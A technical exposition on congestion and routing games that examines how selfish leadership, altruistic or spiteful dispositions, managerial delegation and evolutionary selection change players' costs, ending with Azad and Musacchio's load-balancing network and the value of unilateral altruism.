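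Another kind of guarantee holds on every network. Bonifaci and colleagues describe a rule for a leader that controls a share s of the traffic. Under this rule, the social cost never exceeds the optimal cost of routing 1 + √(1 − s) times as much traffic. This multiplier is 2 with no leader and 1.5 when the leader controls three quarters of the traffic.

The negative result also limits what a group of altruists can achieve, because a leader controlling the same traffic could have committed to doing whatever they do. So if the rest of the traffic is entirely selfish, the social cost on some networks is an arbitrarily large multiple of the optimum, however altruistic the altruists are. By contrast, Po-An Chen and David Kempe proved that if everyone in a crowd has the same positive level of altruism, the price of anarchy is bounded on every network for a broad class of cost functions.

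### Leading for oneself

Now suppose that A leads on the shared road and minimises only its own cost. A's saving from using the road is a(1.5 − a − b). Substituting B's reaction function gives

a(1.5 − a − (1.5 − a)/2) = a(1.5 − a)/2,

which is largest at a = 0.75. B responds with 0.375, so the road carries 1.125 units.

| | A's traffic on the road | B's traffic on the road | A's own cost | B's own cost | Social cost |
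|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither leads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| A leads benevolently | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.938 | 2.4375 |
| A leads selfishly | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.219 | 1.359 | 2.578 |

The selfish leader gains because B responds by cutting its own traffic. If A raised its traffic from 0.5 to 0.6 while B stayed at 0.5, A's cost would rise to 1.26. But if B sees that A has committed to 0.6, it cuts its traffic to 0.45, and A's cost falls to 1.23. Each unit that A adds to the road increases the load by only half a unit, so A adds more traffic than it would if B's traffic were fixed.

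As a selfish leader, A has a cost of 1.219, the same as if both players limited their traffic on the road to 0.375, the equal split of the social optimum. B would also have a cost of 1.219 under that split, but its cost is 1.359 when A leads selfishly, which is higher than if nobody had led. Altruism or any other objective could not lower A's own cost further in this game, because B responds to the amount of traffic A puts on the road, whatever A's objective, and a selfish leader already chooses the amount that minimizes its own cost.

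The outcome depends on commitment, so B must be able to see A's choice and believe it is final. Once B has settled at 0.375, A could lower its cost further by cutting back to 0.5625. If B expected this, it would not withdraw so far, and both would move back towards 0.5.

Only one player can benefit in this way. If A and B both commit to 0.75, each hoping the other will give way, the road carries 1.5 units and both have a cost of 1.5. A game with several leaders may also have no stable outcome. *Multi-Leader Congestion Games with an Adversary* (Harks, Henle and colleagues, 2021) studies players who each pick one resource, knowing that an attacker will then strike the most crowded ones. In one such game, with five players and three resources, some player always wants to switch. However, every game of this kind has an arrangement in which no player could cut its cost by more than a factor of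 about 1.2.

### How much harm a selfish leader does

On the shared road, selfish leadership raises the social cost by about 3 per cent. For two parallel links with affine costs, Goldberg and Polpinit found the example in which selfish leadership does the most damage. In their example, the leader has 3/5 of a unit of traffic and the follower has 2/5. The cost per unit of traffic equals the load on one link and is always 6/5 on the other.

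If the leader and follower choose at the same time, each puts 0.4 on the first link. The leader's cost is 0.56 and the follower's is 0.32. If the leader moves first, it puts its entire 0.6 on that link, and the follower cuts back to 0.3. The leader's cost falls to 0.54 and the follower's rises to 0.39. The social cost rises from 0.88 to 0.93, a ratio of about 1.057.

In both examples, the follower loses three and a half times what the leader gains. The ratio is the same whenever the players share two links, one with a cost proportional to its load and one with a constant cost, as long as neither player runs out of traffic to move.

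For two players on any number of parallel links with affine costs, Goldberg and Polpinit proved that leadership raises the social cost by a factor of at most 1.322. Their proof uses what each player could secure for itself. At the optimum, no link in use costs more than twice as much as the cheapest one. Let m be that cheapest cost, C the optimal social cost, and 1 the total traffic. The leader could commit to an allocation that brings about the optimum, and the follower could fill whatever space the leader leaves below the optimal loads. These two options imply that the players' combined cost is at most 2m and also at most 2C − m. The two limits are weakest relative to C when C = 1.5m, where both equal 4/3 of C. A longer case analysis lowers 4/3 to 1.322. The true worst case is between 1.057 and 1.322.

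Curved costs can make the effect of leadership worse. Goldberg and Polpinit found an example with a ratio of 1.169, in which the cost of the first link is the fourth power of its load. But if the cost of every parallel link is proportional to its load, leadership has no effect on the social cost.

Bonifaci and colleagues point out that on their large networks, even a leader that minimizes only its own cost can incur a cost arbitrarily many times the optimal social cost. A leader can do better than it would in the simultaneous equilibrium, but that equilibrium may itself be very bad.

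### When the follower is a crowd

A selfish leader can push a large follower off a link because the follower cares about the delay to all its own traffic. An independent driver compares only the costs of the two links. In Goldberg and Polpinit's example, the leader has 3/5 of a unit of traffic and the follower has 2/5. If the follower's traffic belonged to independent drivers, none of them would leave the first link whatever the leader did, because its cost would be at most 1, which is less than the second link's 6/5. The leader's best choice would then be to put 0.4 on the first link, as in the simultaneous game. The drivers' total cost would be 0.32, compared with 0.39 if a single firm routed them to minimise that total. A large follower may therefore gain by splitting into independent parts.

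A crowd can still move traffic off a shared link if its alternative becomes more attractive as that link fills up. Goldberg and Polpinit consider a network in which a large player and a crowd each have 630 units of traffic. Each has a private link, and they share a third. With X as the traffic on a link, the cost per unit is X + 30 on the large player's private link, X + 60 on the crowd's and X on the shared link. Without leadership, the large player puts 270 units on the shared link and the crowd puts 210. When the large player leads, it puts 315 units on the shared link and the crowd reduces its share to 187.5. The leader's cost falls by about 1 per cent, from 270,000 to just under 267,000, while the crowd's rises by nearly 5 per cent, from 302,400 to 316,575.

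Selfish leadership does not always harm the others. In the counterexample by Cominetti and colleagues, a large player and a crowd had one unit of traffic each, and the large player could not commit its whole unit to the common link. As a selfish leader it can make that commitment, and the crowd still fills the link up to a load of 1.9. The leader's cost therefore falls from 1.99 to 1.9, while the crowd's does not change.

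A benevolent leader in that game would put only 0.4 units on the link, so little that the crowd could not bring the load up to 1.9. This would lower the social cost from 3.89 to 3.64 but raise the leader's own cost to 2.24. As on the shared road, the two kinds of leader move in opposite directions from the simultaneous equilibrium.

### Whether a selfish leader can find its best commitment

On the shared road, a selfish leader can find its best choice with simple algebra. With many unsplittable followers, it has to predict which equilibrium they will reach after each possible commitment. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2018) studies how hard this is when every player picks a single resource. The followers see the leader's commitment, which may be a random choice with known probabilities, and then settle on a pure equilibrium.

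If all players can use all the resources and costs never fall with use, a simple greedy algorithm finds the best commitment quickly, and the leader gains nothing by randomising. In the unsplittable version of the shared road, for example, a leader that commits to the road has a cost of 1, and the follower takes the alternative at 1.5 because joining the leader would cost it 2. If the leader used the road only half the time, the follower would still stay off it, provided that it broke ties in the leader's favour, but the leader's average cost would rise to 1.25.

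The problem becomes much harder if different players have access to different resources. No fast algorithm can then guarantee an approximation of the leader's lowest possible cost to within any polynomial factor of the game's size unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Castiglioni and colleagues proved that this holds even if the leader has only one available action, so the difficulty lies entirely in working out which resources the followers could settle on.

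Marchesi and colleagues showed that finding the leader's best commitment is no longer easy once an action can consist of two resources, such as a route with two links, even if all players have the same options and costs never fall with use. Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a congestion game. If the puzzle has a solution, the leader can reduce its cost to almost zero; otherwise its cost is 1. A fast way to find the best commitment, or even to roughly approximate its cost, would therefore also show whether the puzzle has a solution.

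They also found a tractable case that may matter in practice. In this case, each player picks one resource, and the followers fall into a fixed number of classes, such as premium and ordinary users, with the same options within each class. If the leader does not randomise, an algorithm can find its best commitment in time that grows polynomially with the number of players. If the leader may randomise, the problem is NP-hard with as few as four classes.

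These are worst-case results. Both papers formulate the hard cases as integer programs, which general-purpose solvers can attempt, and this approach scaled quite well in Castiglioni and colleagues' experiments. But a selfish leader facing many followers on a real network has no simple rule with a guarantee comparable to Largest Latency First's. The leader may have to settle for a commitment that improves on the simultaneous equilibrium, without knowing how far that commitment is from the best one.

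## When a disposition pays the player who has it

A selfish leader gains by fixing its traffic before the others choose theirs. An agent that chooses at the same time as the others can get a similar advantage from its objective, if they know what it is. For example, when B knows that A is spiteful, B expects a crowded road and sends less traffic there. Economists use the word "disposition" for an objective that differs from the player's own cost. The idea that a disposition can benefit its owner by acting as a kind of commitment goes back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling in 1960.

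We assume throughout that the other players can see A's disposition and believe it is genuine. The players then reach an equilibrium in which each minimises its own objective, given the others' traffic. A's designer wants to know which objective gives A the lowest cost to itself at the resulting equilibrium.

### The selfish leader's cost as a limit

However its designer builds it, A cannot have a lower own cost than a selfish leader would. Once A makes a choice x, the other players settle on choices from which none of them would gain by moving alone. Call these choices a response to x. There may be several responses to the same x, so suppose that the selfish leader always gets the one that gives it the lowest own cost. The leader's cost is then L, the lowest own cost that A can have over all choices x and all responses to them.

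Now let A minimise something else, such as the social cost, and let x* be A's choice at the resulting equilibrium. Every other player is doing the best it can given x* and what the rest are doing, so their choices are a response to x*. This combination of choices was available to the leader, and L is the leader's lowest cost over all such combinations, so A's own cost is at least L.

The proof holds whatever A's objective is, so it covers altruism, spite, fairness and even false beliefs about costs. But it assumes that the others react only to what A does. If B were reciprocal and left the road to A as a reward for A's good character, A's cost could be lower than any leader's.

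On the shared road, L is about 1.219. A's cost is 1.25 when it is selfish, so no disposition can lower its cost by more than about 0.03.

### The effect of a small weight

Altruism may move A towards this limit or away from it. For small weights, the direction depends on how B reacts.

Let A and B use amounts a and b of the contested resource, and let r(a) be B's reaction function, with slope r′. When A's designer raises θ slightly from zero, A's use changes and B's use changes in response. A's own cost then changes at the rate

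dC_A/dθ = (∂C_A/∂a)(da/dθ) + (∂C_A/∂b) r′ (da/dθ).

The term with ∂C_A/∂a is the direct effect of A's changing its own use while B's stays fixed. At θ = 0 this term is zero, because a selfish player at equilibrium has already chosen the use that minimises its own cost, and small moves away from a minimum cost almost nothing. Only the indirect effect, through B, remains:

dC_A/dθ = (harm that B's use does to A) × (slope of B's reaction function) × (change in A's use).

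In a congestion game, B's use harms A, so the first factor is positive. Altruism makes A use less, so the last factor is negative. The sign of the product therefore depends on the slope. If the players' choices are strategic substitutes, B uses more when A uses less, so the slope is negative and a little altruism raises A's own cost. If they are strategic complements, B uses less when A does, so the slope is positive and a little altruism lowers A's own cost. A little spite has the opposite effect in each case.

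Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2005), in *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences*, derive a rule of this kind for symmetric two-player games. They assume smooth payoffs, an equilibrium where neither player's choice is at the edge of its range, and a single best reply to each choice by the other player. They also assume that both reaction functions have slopes between −1 and 1, which guarantees a unique equilibrium and ensures that altruism reduces A's use. For any fixed b, an altruist uses less than a selfish player, but B then reacts, A reacts to that, and so on. These rounds multiply A's initial cut by 1/(1 − s_A s_B), where s_A and s_B are the two slopes. This factor is positive because the product of the slopes is below 1.

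A has half a unit of traffic on the shared road, so each extra unit of B's traffic there raises A's cost by 0.5. B adds half a unit for each unit A removes, a reaction slope of −0.5. For each unit of θ, A's use of the road falls by 1/4 before B reacts and by 1/3 once both have finished adjusting to each other. Altruism therefore raises A's own cost by 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−1/3) = 1/12 per unit of θ.

With θ = 0.1, for example, A's cost rises from 1.25 to about 1.259. A's withdrawal from the road would have added only 0.001 if B had not changed its traffic, and B's extra traffic adds the other 0.008. B's cost falls to about 1.232, a drop nearly twice as large as A's increase.

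Summaries of this literature sometimes state the rule in terms of externalities, the effects of one player's action on another's payoff. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* links altruism to positive externalities and spite to negative ones. This link holds in the standard model, where a single parameter sets both the externality and the slope of the players' reactions, but not in general. An altruist changes its action in whichever direction helps the other player, so the sign of the externality enters the calculation twice and cancels out. For example, contributions to a public good have a positive externality, but a little visible altruism reduces the altruist's own payoff if each player contributes less when the other contributes more. Congestion always has a negative externality, but altruism can still raise the altruist's payoff if the others'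 reactions slope upwards.

### Every weight on the shared road

The rule covers only small weights, but the shared road is simple enough to solve for all of them. A's reaction function is a = (1.5 − (1 + θ)b)/2, and a selfish B has b = (1.5 − a)/2. Both hold when

a = 1.5(1 − θ)/(3 − θ) and b = 1.5/(3 − θ).

The road then costs 1.5/(3 − θ) less per unit than the alternative. A's saving is this amount times a, so its own cost is

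1.5 − 2.25(1 − θ)/(3 − θ)².

| A's θ | A's traffic on the road | B's traffic on the road | A's own cost | B's own cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.23 | 1.41 | 2.64 |
| −1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.219 | 1.359 | 2.578 |
| −0.5 | 0.643 | 0.429 | 1.224 | 1.316 | 2.541 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.32 | 1.14 | 2.46 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.9375 | 2.4375 |

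If A is an equal-weight altruist, it ends up leaving the road altogether. A wants the total on the road to be 0.75, so when B has 0.5 there, A drops to 0.25. B then rises to 0.625, A drops to 0.125, B rises to about 0.69, and this continues until A has nothing on the road and B has 0.75. A's cost rises from 1.25 to 1.5, the same as if the road did not exist, and B's falls to 0.9375.

The altruist, A, brings about the social optimum alone, as a benevolent leader would. It can do so because the social cost depends only on the total traffic and B never puts more than 0.75 on the road, so A can always choose its own traffic to make the total exactly 0.75. As with the benevolent leader, only A loses, and B gains five times as much as the group does.

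A's own cost is lowest at θ = −1, where the outcome is the same as under a selfish leader. With this weight, A minimises C_A − C_B, the difference between the two players' costs. On the shared road this difference is

(a² − 1.5a) − (b² − 1.5b).

One part depends only on a and the other only on b, so A's best choice is 0.75 whatever B does. A spiteful A with this weight behaves exactly like a leader that has already committed.

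Moderate spite, meaning any weight θ between −3 and 0, gives A a lower own cost than selfishness does. At θ = −3, A sends its whole unit down the road and its cost is back at 1.25. Within this range, A's gain is always small, and B always loses more than A gains.

### When the others hold back too

Two shops that set prices are a standard example of complements. Some routing networks also produce complements, such as one with two links joined by a costly cross link. Miller and Pazgal (2001) analyse firms with competing products and no production costs in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*. If firm A charges p and firm B charges q, A sells 1 − p + zq units, where z, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the products compete. A firm holds back by charging more, which sends customers to its rival, and the rival's best reply is to charge more too.

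When z = 1/2 and both firms are selfish, each charges 0.667 and earns 0.444. If A's manager also counts B's profit, with a weight of about 0.26, A's price rises to 0.714 and B's to 0.679. Both firms gain, with A earning 0.446 and B earning 0.460. A's profit is as high as a selfish leader's would be. B gains more because it benefits from A's higher price without raising its own as far.

Even here, A earns less than a selfish firm would once the weight exceeds about 0.52. With equal weights, A charges 0.857 and earns 0.429, while B earns 0.510. A small weight directly reduces A's profit very little, but this loss grows roughly with the square of the change in A's price, while the gain from B's reaction grows only in proportion to the change.

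A formula gives the weight at which A does as well as a selfish leader. The leader stops adjusting its choice when the direct effect on its own cost exactly offsets the effect of B's reaction. An altruist stops when the direct effect offsets θ times the effect on B. The two stop at the same place if

θ = (slope of B's reaction function) × (effect of B's choice on A) / (effect of A's choice on B).

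On the shared road, the leader has twice as much traffic as B, so each unit of B's traffic harms the leader twice as much as each unit of the leader's traffic harms B. The weight is the slope times this ratio, or −0.5 × 2 = −1. In the pricing example, the slope is 0.25 and the ratio is about 1.05, so the weight is about 0.26. The best visible weight is therefore usually well below 1 for players of similar size whose reaction functions have slopes between −1 and 1.

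### Owners who hire managers

Economists developed much of this theory by asking what company owners should pay their managers to do. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987), each owner wants profit but can reward the manager for a mix of profit and sales revenue. The managers see each other's contracts and then compete. An owner who chooses the contract well can become a Stackelberg leader over the rival's manager.

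The shared road corresponds to a market in which the price is 2.5 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make. A manager whose reward puts weight w on profit and 1 − w on sales revenue behaves as if the unit cost were w. If only A's owner uses such a contract, the best w is 0.625. A's manager then produces 0.75 and B's manager cuts output to 0.375, the same quantities as when A is a selfish leader. A false belief could produce the same outcome on the road. A would put 0.75 there if it thought the alternative cost 1.875 per unit instead of 1.5.

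The advantage disappears when both owners do this. Each then sets w = 0.7, both managers produce 0.6, and each firm's profit falls from 0.25 to 0.18. A and B can also both end up worse off if their designers both choose altruism weights. In one equilibrium, each designer chooses θ = −1/3, both players put 0.5625 on the road, and each has a cost of about 1.289 instead of 1.25. In another, A has θ = −1 and B remains selfish. B cannot gain from a disposition of its own there, because A no longer reacts to B's choices.

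Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete on price, owners want the opposite kind of manager, one with a reason to keep sales low and prices high. In *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, Sklivas (1987) also found that delegation moves firms closer to perfect competition when they choose quantities and closer to collusion when they choose prices.

Fershtman and Judd do not let owners tie a manager's pay to the rival's profit, partly because rewarding a manager for raising it might be illegal as collusion. Miller and Pazgal do allow this, and their weight on the rival's profit has the same form as θ. When both owners choose, the equilibrium weight is z/(2 − z) if the managers set prices and −z/(2 + z) if they set quantities. With z = 1/2, these are 1/3 and −1/5. Owners of the same two firms, with the same products and customers, therefore want altruistic managers when managers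 set prices and spiteful ones when they set quantities.

The final prices and profits are the same in both cases. Each firm earns about 0.469, compared with 0.444 for selfish firms that set prices and 0.48 for selfish firms that set quantities. Whether a disposition is worth having thus depends on what the players choose and how they respond, not only on who competes with whom.

### Dispositions that spread

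Another group of economists asked which dispositions would survive if successful ones became more common. In their model, players meet in pairs, act on their dispositions and receive their actual payoffs. Dispositions that earn higher payoffs then spread, either through biological reproduction or because people copy the decision rules of those who do well.

In Bester and Güth's model (*Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, 1998), a player that chooses x against y receives x(m − by − x). The players' choices are substitutes if b is positive and complements if b is negative. They allowed only weights between 0 and 1 on the other player's payoff, and found that altruism with a weight of −b/(2 + b) is stable under complements, while selfishness is stable under substitutes.

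The second half of that result came from leaving out spite. Bolle (2000) allowed negative weights in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?*, and the same formula then applied to substitutes, giving a spiteful weight. That same year, Alex Possajennikov extended the result to a wider range of b. Heifetz and colleagues later proved that, for moderate values of b, a population that starts with any mixture of weights from −1 to 1 converges to the weight the formula gives.

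Alger (2022) illustrates the advantage of spite in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* with people who fish in the same lake. With b = 1/2 and m = 10, two selfish players each put in 4 units of effort and receive 16. If one of them places a weight of −1/2 on the other's payoff, it puts in about 4.52, the other cuts back to 3.87, and their payoffs are about 16.02 and 14.98. The spiteful player's gain is small, but it means a few such players could spread in a selfish population.

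Under substitutes, everyone is worse off once negative weights are common. Two players with a weight of −1/2 receive about 14.8 each, and even at the stable weight of −1/5, where selection leads, they receive only 15.6. Under complements, selection raises everyone's payoff. With b = −1/2, the stable weight is 1/3, and two altruists receive about 46.9 each, compared with 44.4 for two selfish players.

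### How general the effect is

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves a general theorem for games with any finite number of players. In almost every such game with smooth payoffs and continuous choices, and for almost every family of dispositions, some nonzero degree of the disposition gives its owner a higher payoff than having none. The theorem answers a possible objection that the examples above, which all use simple formulas, rely on dispositions chosen to suit the games.

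Their proof uses the two effects in the rule for small weights. The direct effect is zero at a selfish equilibrium. The indirect effect could also be zero, but only by coincidence, and almost any small change to the payoffs would make it nonzero. So selfishness is almost never the best disposition for a player to have when others can see it.

Heifetz and colleagues note that if a small degree of altruism helps the player who has it, a small degree of spite hurts, and vice versa. A designer therefore needs to know the slope of the others' reactions to choose between altruism and spite. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a large benefit, which can be as small as it was at the lake.

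It is easier to predict whether some dispositions pay than whether altruism does. In Bester and Güth's model, Heifetz and colleagues found that overconfidence, a belief that one's own actions bring higher returns than they do, pays under both substitutes and complements. An overconfident player does more. This helps that player because the other responds by doing less under substitutes, where the other's actions are harmful, and more under complements, where they are beneficial.

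### Where the simple rule fails

Possajennikov's extension includes values of b above 2, where selfish players' reaction functions have slopes steeper than −1. The rule for small weights then gives the wrong answer. Suppose that each unit of the other player's traffic slows a player three times as much as a unit of its own, so A's saving is a(1.5 − a − 3b), where a and b are now the two players' traffic. Two selfish players each use 0.3 units at equilibrium and save 0.09. If A has θ = 0.1, A uses 0.33 units at equilibrium and B uses 0.25. A's saving rises to about 0.134 and B's falls to about 0.065, although the choices are substitutes.

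Altruism lowers A's best reply to any given amount of B's traffic, yet A uses more at the new equilibrium. This happens because the product of the two slopes is now above 1, which makes the factor 1/(1 − s_A s_B) negative and reverses the direction of the change. Milchtaich identified the same kind of instability when whole groups become more altruistic. This result is a poor reason to build an altruistic agent, because players who respond to each other in turn would move away from the equilibrium.

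Small weights may also have no effect. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their argument does not apply when players are at the edge of their range or have only a few options. On the unsplittable version of the shared road, where only one player takes the road, no positive weight changes either equilibrium. But if A's weight is below −1/2, A will take the road even when B is there, because the harm to B matters more to A than its own extra 0.5. B then does best to stay away, so A is sure to get the road.

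In the circle of three unsplittable players, even the slightest spite can help everyone. When each player is stuck at a cost of 5, one that returns to its home pair leaves its own cost unchanged and raises the others' combined cost by 1. A slightly altruistic player therefore stays, while a slightly spiteful one returns. The other two then follow, as they would follow a benevolent leader, and everyone's cost falls to 2. This depends on the exact tie between the player's costs of staying and returning, but it shows that a disposition can matter by removing a bad equilibrium as well as by shifting a good one.

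Repeated games raise a different difficulty, because they usually have many equilibria and a disposition can change which threats are credible. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, study pairs who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In one example, each player receives 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 10 and the other player receives nothing. Two selfish players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after any defection, if they care enough about the future. Two altruists who give each other's payoffs a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 cannot do so, however patient they are, because they care too much about each other to carry out the threat but not enough to cooperate without it.

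## A network in which the lone altruist gains

In the pricing example, a mildly altruistic firm raised its own profit by less than 1 per cent. Azad and Musacchio built a routing network in which a lone altruist can gain far more. In their main example, two selfish players ruin each other's best route, and the damage stops if one of them does not take part.

Players A and B each have one unit of traffic to send to the same destination, and each has a home link that leads straight there. A cross link runs in each direction between their starting points, so each player can also send traffic through the other's starting point and over the other's home link. Azad and Musacchio call this a load-balancing network. A cross link costs c per unit of traffic, however much it carries.

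The home links have a kinked cost. A home link carrying X units costs nothing per unit up to a load of 1 − δ. Beyond that, the cost per unit is

L + g(X − 1), where g = L/δ.

L is therefore the cost per unit at a load of 1, and g is the slope above the kink. With L = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the slope is 100. The link is free at a load of 0.999, costs 0.1 per unit at 1, and 0.2 at 1.001. Azad and Musacchio chose this shape because it is easy to compute with and resembles the delay in a queue, which rises sharply as the queue nears its capacity. They think of the cross links as having plenty of capacity but expensive to use. Here c = 1.

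At the social optimum, all traffic uses the home links and each player's cost is 0.1. If the players swapped equal amounts of traffic, the loads on the home links would stay the same, but the cross links would add to both players' costs.

### How two selfish players flood each other's links

Suppose both players start with all their traffic at home. If A sends 0.001 units across, the load on its home link drops to 0.999 and the link's cost falls to zero. A's only cost is then for the traffic it sent away, 0.001 × (1 + 0.2) = 0.0012. B's home link now carries 1.001 units, so B's cost doubles to 0.2.

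B can do the same to A, but it has to send 0.002 units to bring its own link back down to 0.999. Its cost falls to 0.0024 and A's rises to about 0.2. A then sends 0.003, B sends 0.004, and so on for nearly 500 moves.

The exchange slows down when each player has almost half its traffic on the other's link. If A sends a fraction u of its traffic across, sending slightly more lowers the cost of its home link for the remaining 1 − u, but raises the cost of B's link for the u already there. At equal loads, the gain per unit moved is 100(1 − u) and the loss is 100u + 1, where the 1 is the price of the cross link. These are equal at u = 0.495. In general, each player sends

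(1 − c/g)/2

across at the selfish equilibrium, and its own cost is L + c(1 − c/g)/2. Here that is 0.1 + 0.495 = 0.595, or 5.95 times the optimum. Azad and Musacchio's prose puts the loss for this example at about 50 times, but their formula gives 5.95. It would give 46 if the cross link cost 10.

Independent drivers avoid this outcome because each one compares 0.1 for the home link with 1.1 for the detour and stays on the home link. Only a large player gains from sending part of its traffic on a worse route to speed up the rest.

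### What happens if one player stays at home

Suppose A keeps all its traffic on its home link, whatever B does. B's best reply is to send 0.001 units across to A's link, just enough to reduce the cost of its own home link to zero. Sending more would add to B's detour cost without reducing its home link's cost any further. A's link then carries 1.001 units, so A's cost is 0.2 and B's is 0.0012.

A and B both do much better than at the selfish equilibrium, where each had a cost of 0.595. B gains more, as the other player did in the pricing example, but A's cost also falls by about two thirds. The social cost is 0.2012, compared with 0.2 at the optimum.

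Azad and Musacchio measure this gain by the value of unilateral altruism. This is a player's own cost at the selfish equilibrium, divided by its own cost at the best equilibrium it can reach by being altruistic while everyone else is selfish. If there are several selfish equilibria, the ratio uses the one where that player's cost is lowest. The value is never below 1, since the player could always put zero weight on others' costs. In this example it is 0.595/0.2, or just under 3.

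They prove that the value has no upper limit. They first show that the selfish equilibrium is unique, so no other selfish equilibrium could give A a cost below 0.595. Next, they show that if A stays at home, B's best reply is to send δ across, and that a sufficiently altruistic A has no reason to move in response. A's cost at this equilibrium is 2L, which does not depend on the cross link. The selfish cost contains the term c(1 − c/g)/2, which grows without limit if c rises and g rises faster. At c = 10, with the other numbers unchanged, the selfish cost is 4.6, A's cost as an altruist is still 0.2, and the value is 23.

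Azad and Musacchio extend the result to n players, each with a home link and cross links to all the others, but two details of the proof need correcting. First, the formula for selfish traffic omits a factor of 1/(n − 1). With it, each player sends (n − 1)/n × (1 − c/g) over its cross links, so three selfish players each send 0.66 and incur a cost of 0.76. Second, the proof has the altruist keep all its traffic on its home link while each of the others sends δ there. With three or more players this is not quite an equilibrium, because a selfish player would rather send its δ to another selfish player's uncongested link than to the altruist's congested one.

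The selfish players are no longer tempted to do this if they already send each other at least (n + 1)δ each. The altruist's link then carries 1 + (n − 1)δ and its cost is nL, or 0.3 with three players. For any fixed n, this cost stays the same as c rises, so the value of unilateral altruism is still unbounded.

### Why B holds back when A does

On the shared road, B filled half of any space that A left, but here B generally sends more across when A does. If A sends u units across, B's best reply is u + 0.001 for any u up to 0.493. Beyond that, B's reply rises more slowly at first, but it never falls as u increases, so the players' choices are strategic complements.

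When A keeps more traffic on its home link, that link becomes more crowded and B's becomes less crowded. Both changes give B less reason to send traffic to A's link.

By the rule for small weights, this upward slope means that a little altruism lowers the altruist's own cost. The reduction is tiny, however. With θ = 0.25, A's cost falls from 0.595 to about 0.5946. The large gain requires a weight close to 1.

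To see why, suppose that A is at home, B has sent its 0.001 across, and A considers sending a little traffic of its own. For each unit it sends, its own cost falls by 99.2 and B's rises by 99.8. Almost all of A's saving is a cost shifted to B, and the net loss to the two of them is only 0.6. A stays at home if θ × 99.8 is at least 99.2, which requires θ to be at least 0.994. The general condition is

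θ ≥ (g + 2L − c)/(g − 2L),

so equal weight is enough whenever c is at least 4L. Azad and Musacchio give a slightly stricter range, in which the altruist weighs B's cost more heavily than its own.

The gain is much smaller if A is somewhat less altruistic. At an equilibrium, A's own cost can be as low as 0.2 once θ reaches 0.994, but no lower than about 0.36 with θ = 0.99 or 0.575 with θ = 0.9.

### Many equilibria, most of them worse

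Even an equal-weight altruist is not guaranteed a cost of 0.2, because that is the cost in only the best of a continuum of equilibria. Suppose that A sends q across and B sends q + 0.001, which is B's best reply. B's home link is then exactly at the kink, and A's carries 1.001 units. If A sent more across, the cost of using B's link would rise sharply, and the harm to B would outweigh A's saving. If A sent less, the cost of using its own link would rise at a rate of 100 per unit, and the total cost would also rise.

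Neither player would move from any such arrangement with q between 0 and 0.493. A's own cost is 0.2 + 0.8q, which ranges from 0.2 to about 0.594.

| | A sends across | B sends across | A's own cost | B's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at home (the optimum) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both selfish | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| A altruistic, best equilibrium | 0 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0012 |
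| A altruistic, worst equilibrium | 0.493 | 0.494 | 0.594 | 0.593 |

The value of unilateral altruism is calculated from the best of these equilibria, which the players may not reach. Suppose they are at the selfish equilibrium when A's designer changes A's weight from 0 to 1. A cuts the amount it sends across from 0.495 to 0.494, and B responds by sending 0.4945. A then cuts to 0.4935, and B to 0.49425. The steps shrink quickly, and the players settle at 0.493 and 0.494, the worst equilibrium on the list. The change in weight has lowered A's own cost by less than 0.001.

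If the network is new and both players start at home, an altruistic A does much better. B sends 0.001 across, A has no reason to respond, and they stay at the best equilibrium. The same agent with the same weight can therefore end up at either extreme, depending on where it starts.

Altruism would not move the players from the worst equilibrium to the best. If A withdrew all its traffic from B's link at once, its home link would carry 1.494 units and A's cost would jump to 49.5 until B reacted. A could instead withdraw 0.001 at a time and let B follow. The first step would raise A's cost from about 0.594 to 0.644, and B's reply would then bring it to just below where it started. But an equal-weight altruist would not take even this step, because with B's traffic fixed it adds about 0.1 to the social cost.

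A selfish leader also has a cost of 0.2. B's reply to u is u + 0.001 over most of the range, so the leader's cost there is 0.2 + 0.8u, and its best commitment is to keep everything at home. Altruism therefore does no better than commitment in this network, as the general limit on dispositions requires, and it does as well only at the best equilibrium. Azad and Musacchio say that the altruist has to "credibly commit" to being altruistic, since B holds back only if it expects A to hold back too.

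Both the idea that altruism could lower a player's own cost and the difficulty with multiple equilibria go back to earlier work on the same kind of network. In *From Altruism to Non-Cooperation in Routing Games*, Azad, Altman and El-Azouzi (2008) computed equilibria for a range of weights, with straight-line costs and with queueing delays. In some examples, a player's own cost fell as it gave more weight to the other player's cost, which they called a "paradox in cooperation". A version of this work appeared at a conference as *Routing games* (2010).

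They also found that altruism can create bad equilibria. In one example, the first player has two units of traffic, the second has one, and the first puts 93 per cent of its total weight on the second's cost. Opening the cross links leaves the old equilibrium in place but adds another, in which the players send almost all their traffic over each other's links. The first player's cost is then 2.06 instead of 0.95, and the second's is 0.91 instead of 0.32.

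For parallel links, Azad and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique if every player's θ is below 1. The proof assumes that costs are smooth and always rise with load. The kinked cost meets neither condition, and the example above has a continuum of equilibria when θ is between 0.5 and 1.

### Rounding the corner

No real link has a perfectly sharp kink, so suppose that the slope instead rises smoothly from 0 to 100 over a very narrow range of loads around 0.999. The selfish equilibrium hardly changes, and a selfish leader still stays at home, at a cost of about 0.2. For an equal-weight altruist, however, the continuum of equilibria shrinks to a single one, which for c = 1 is near the bad end of the original continuum.

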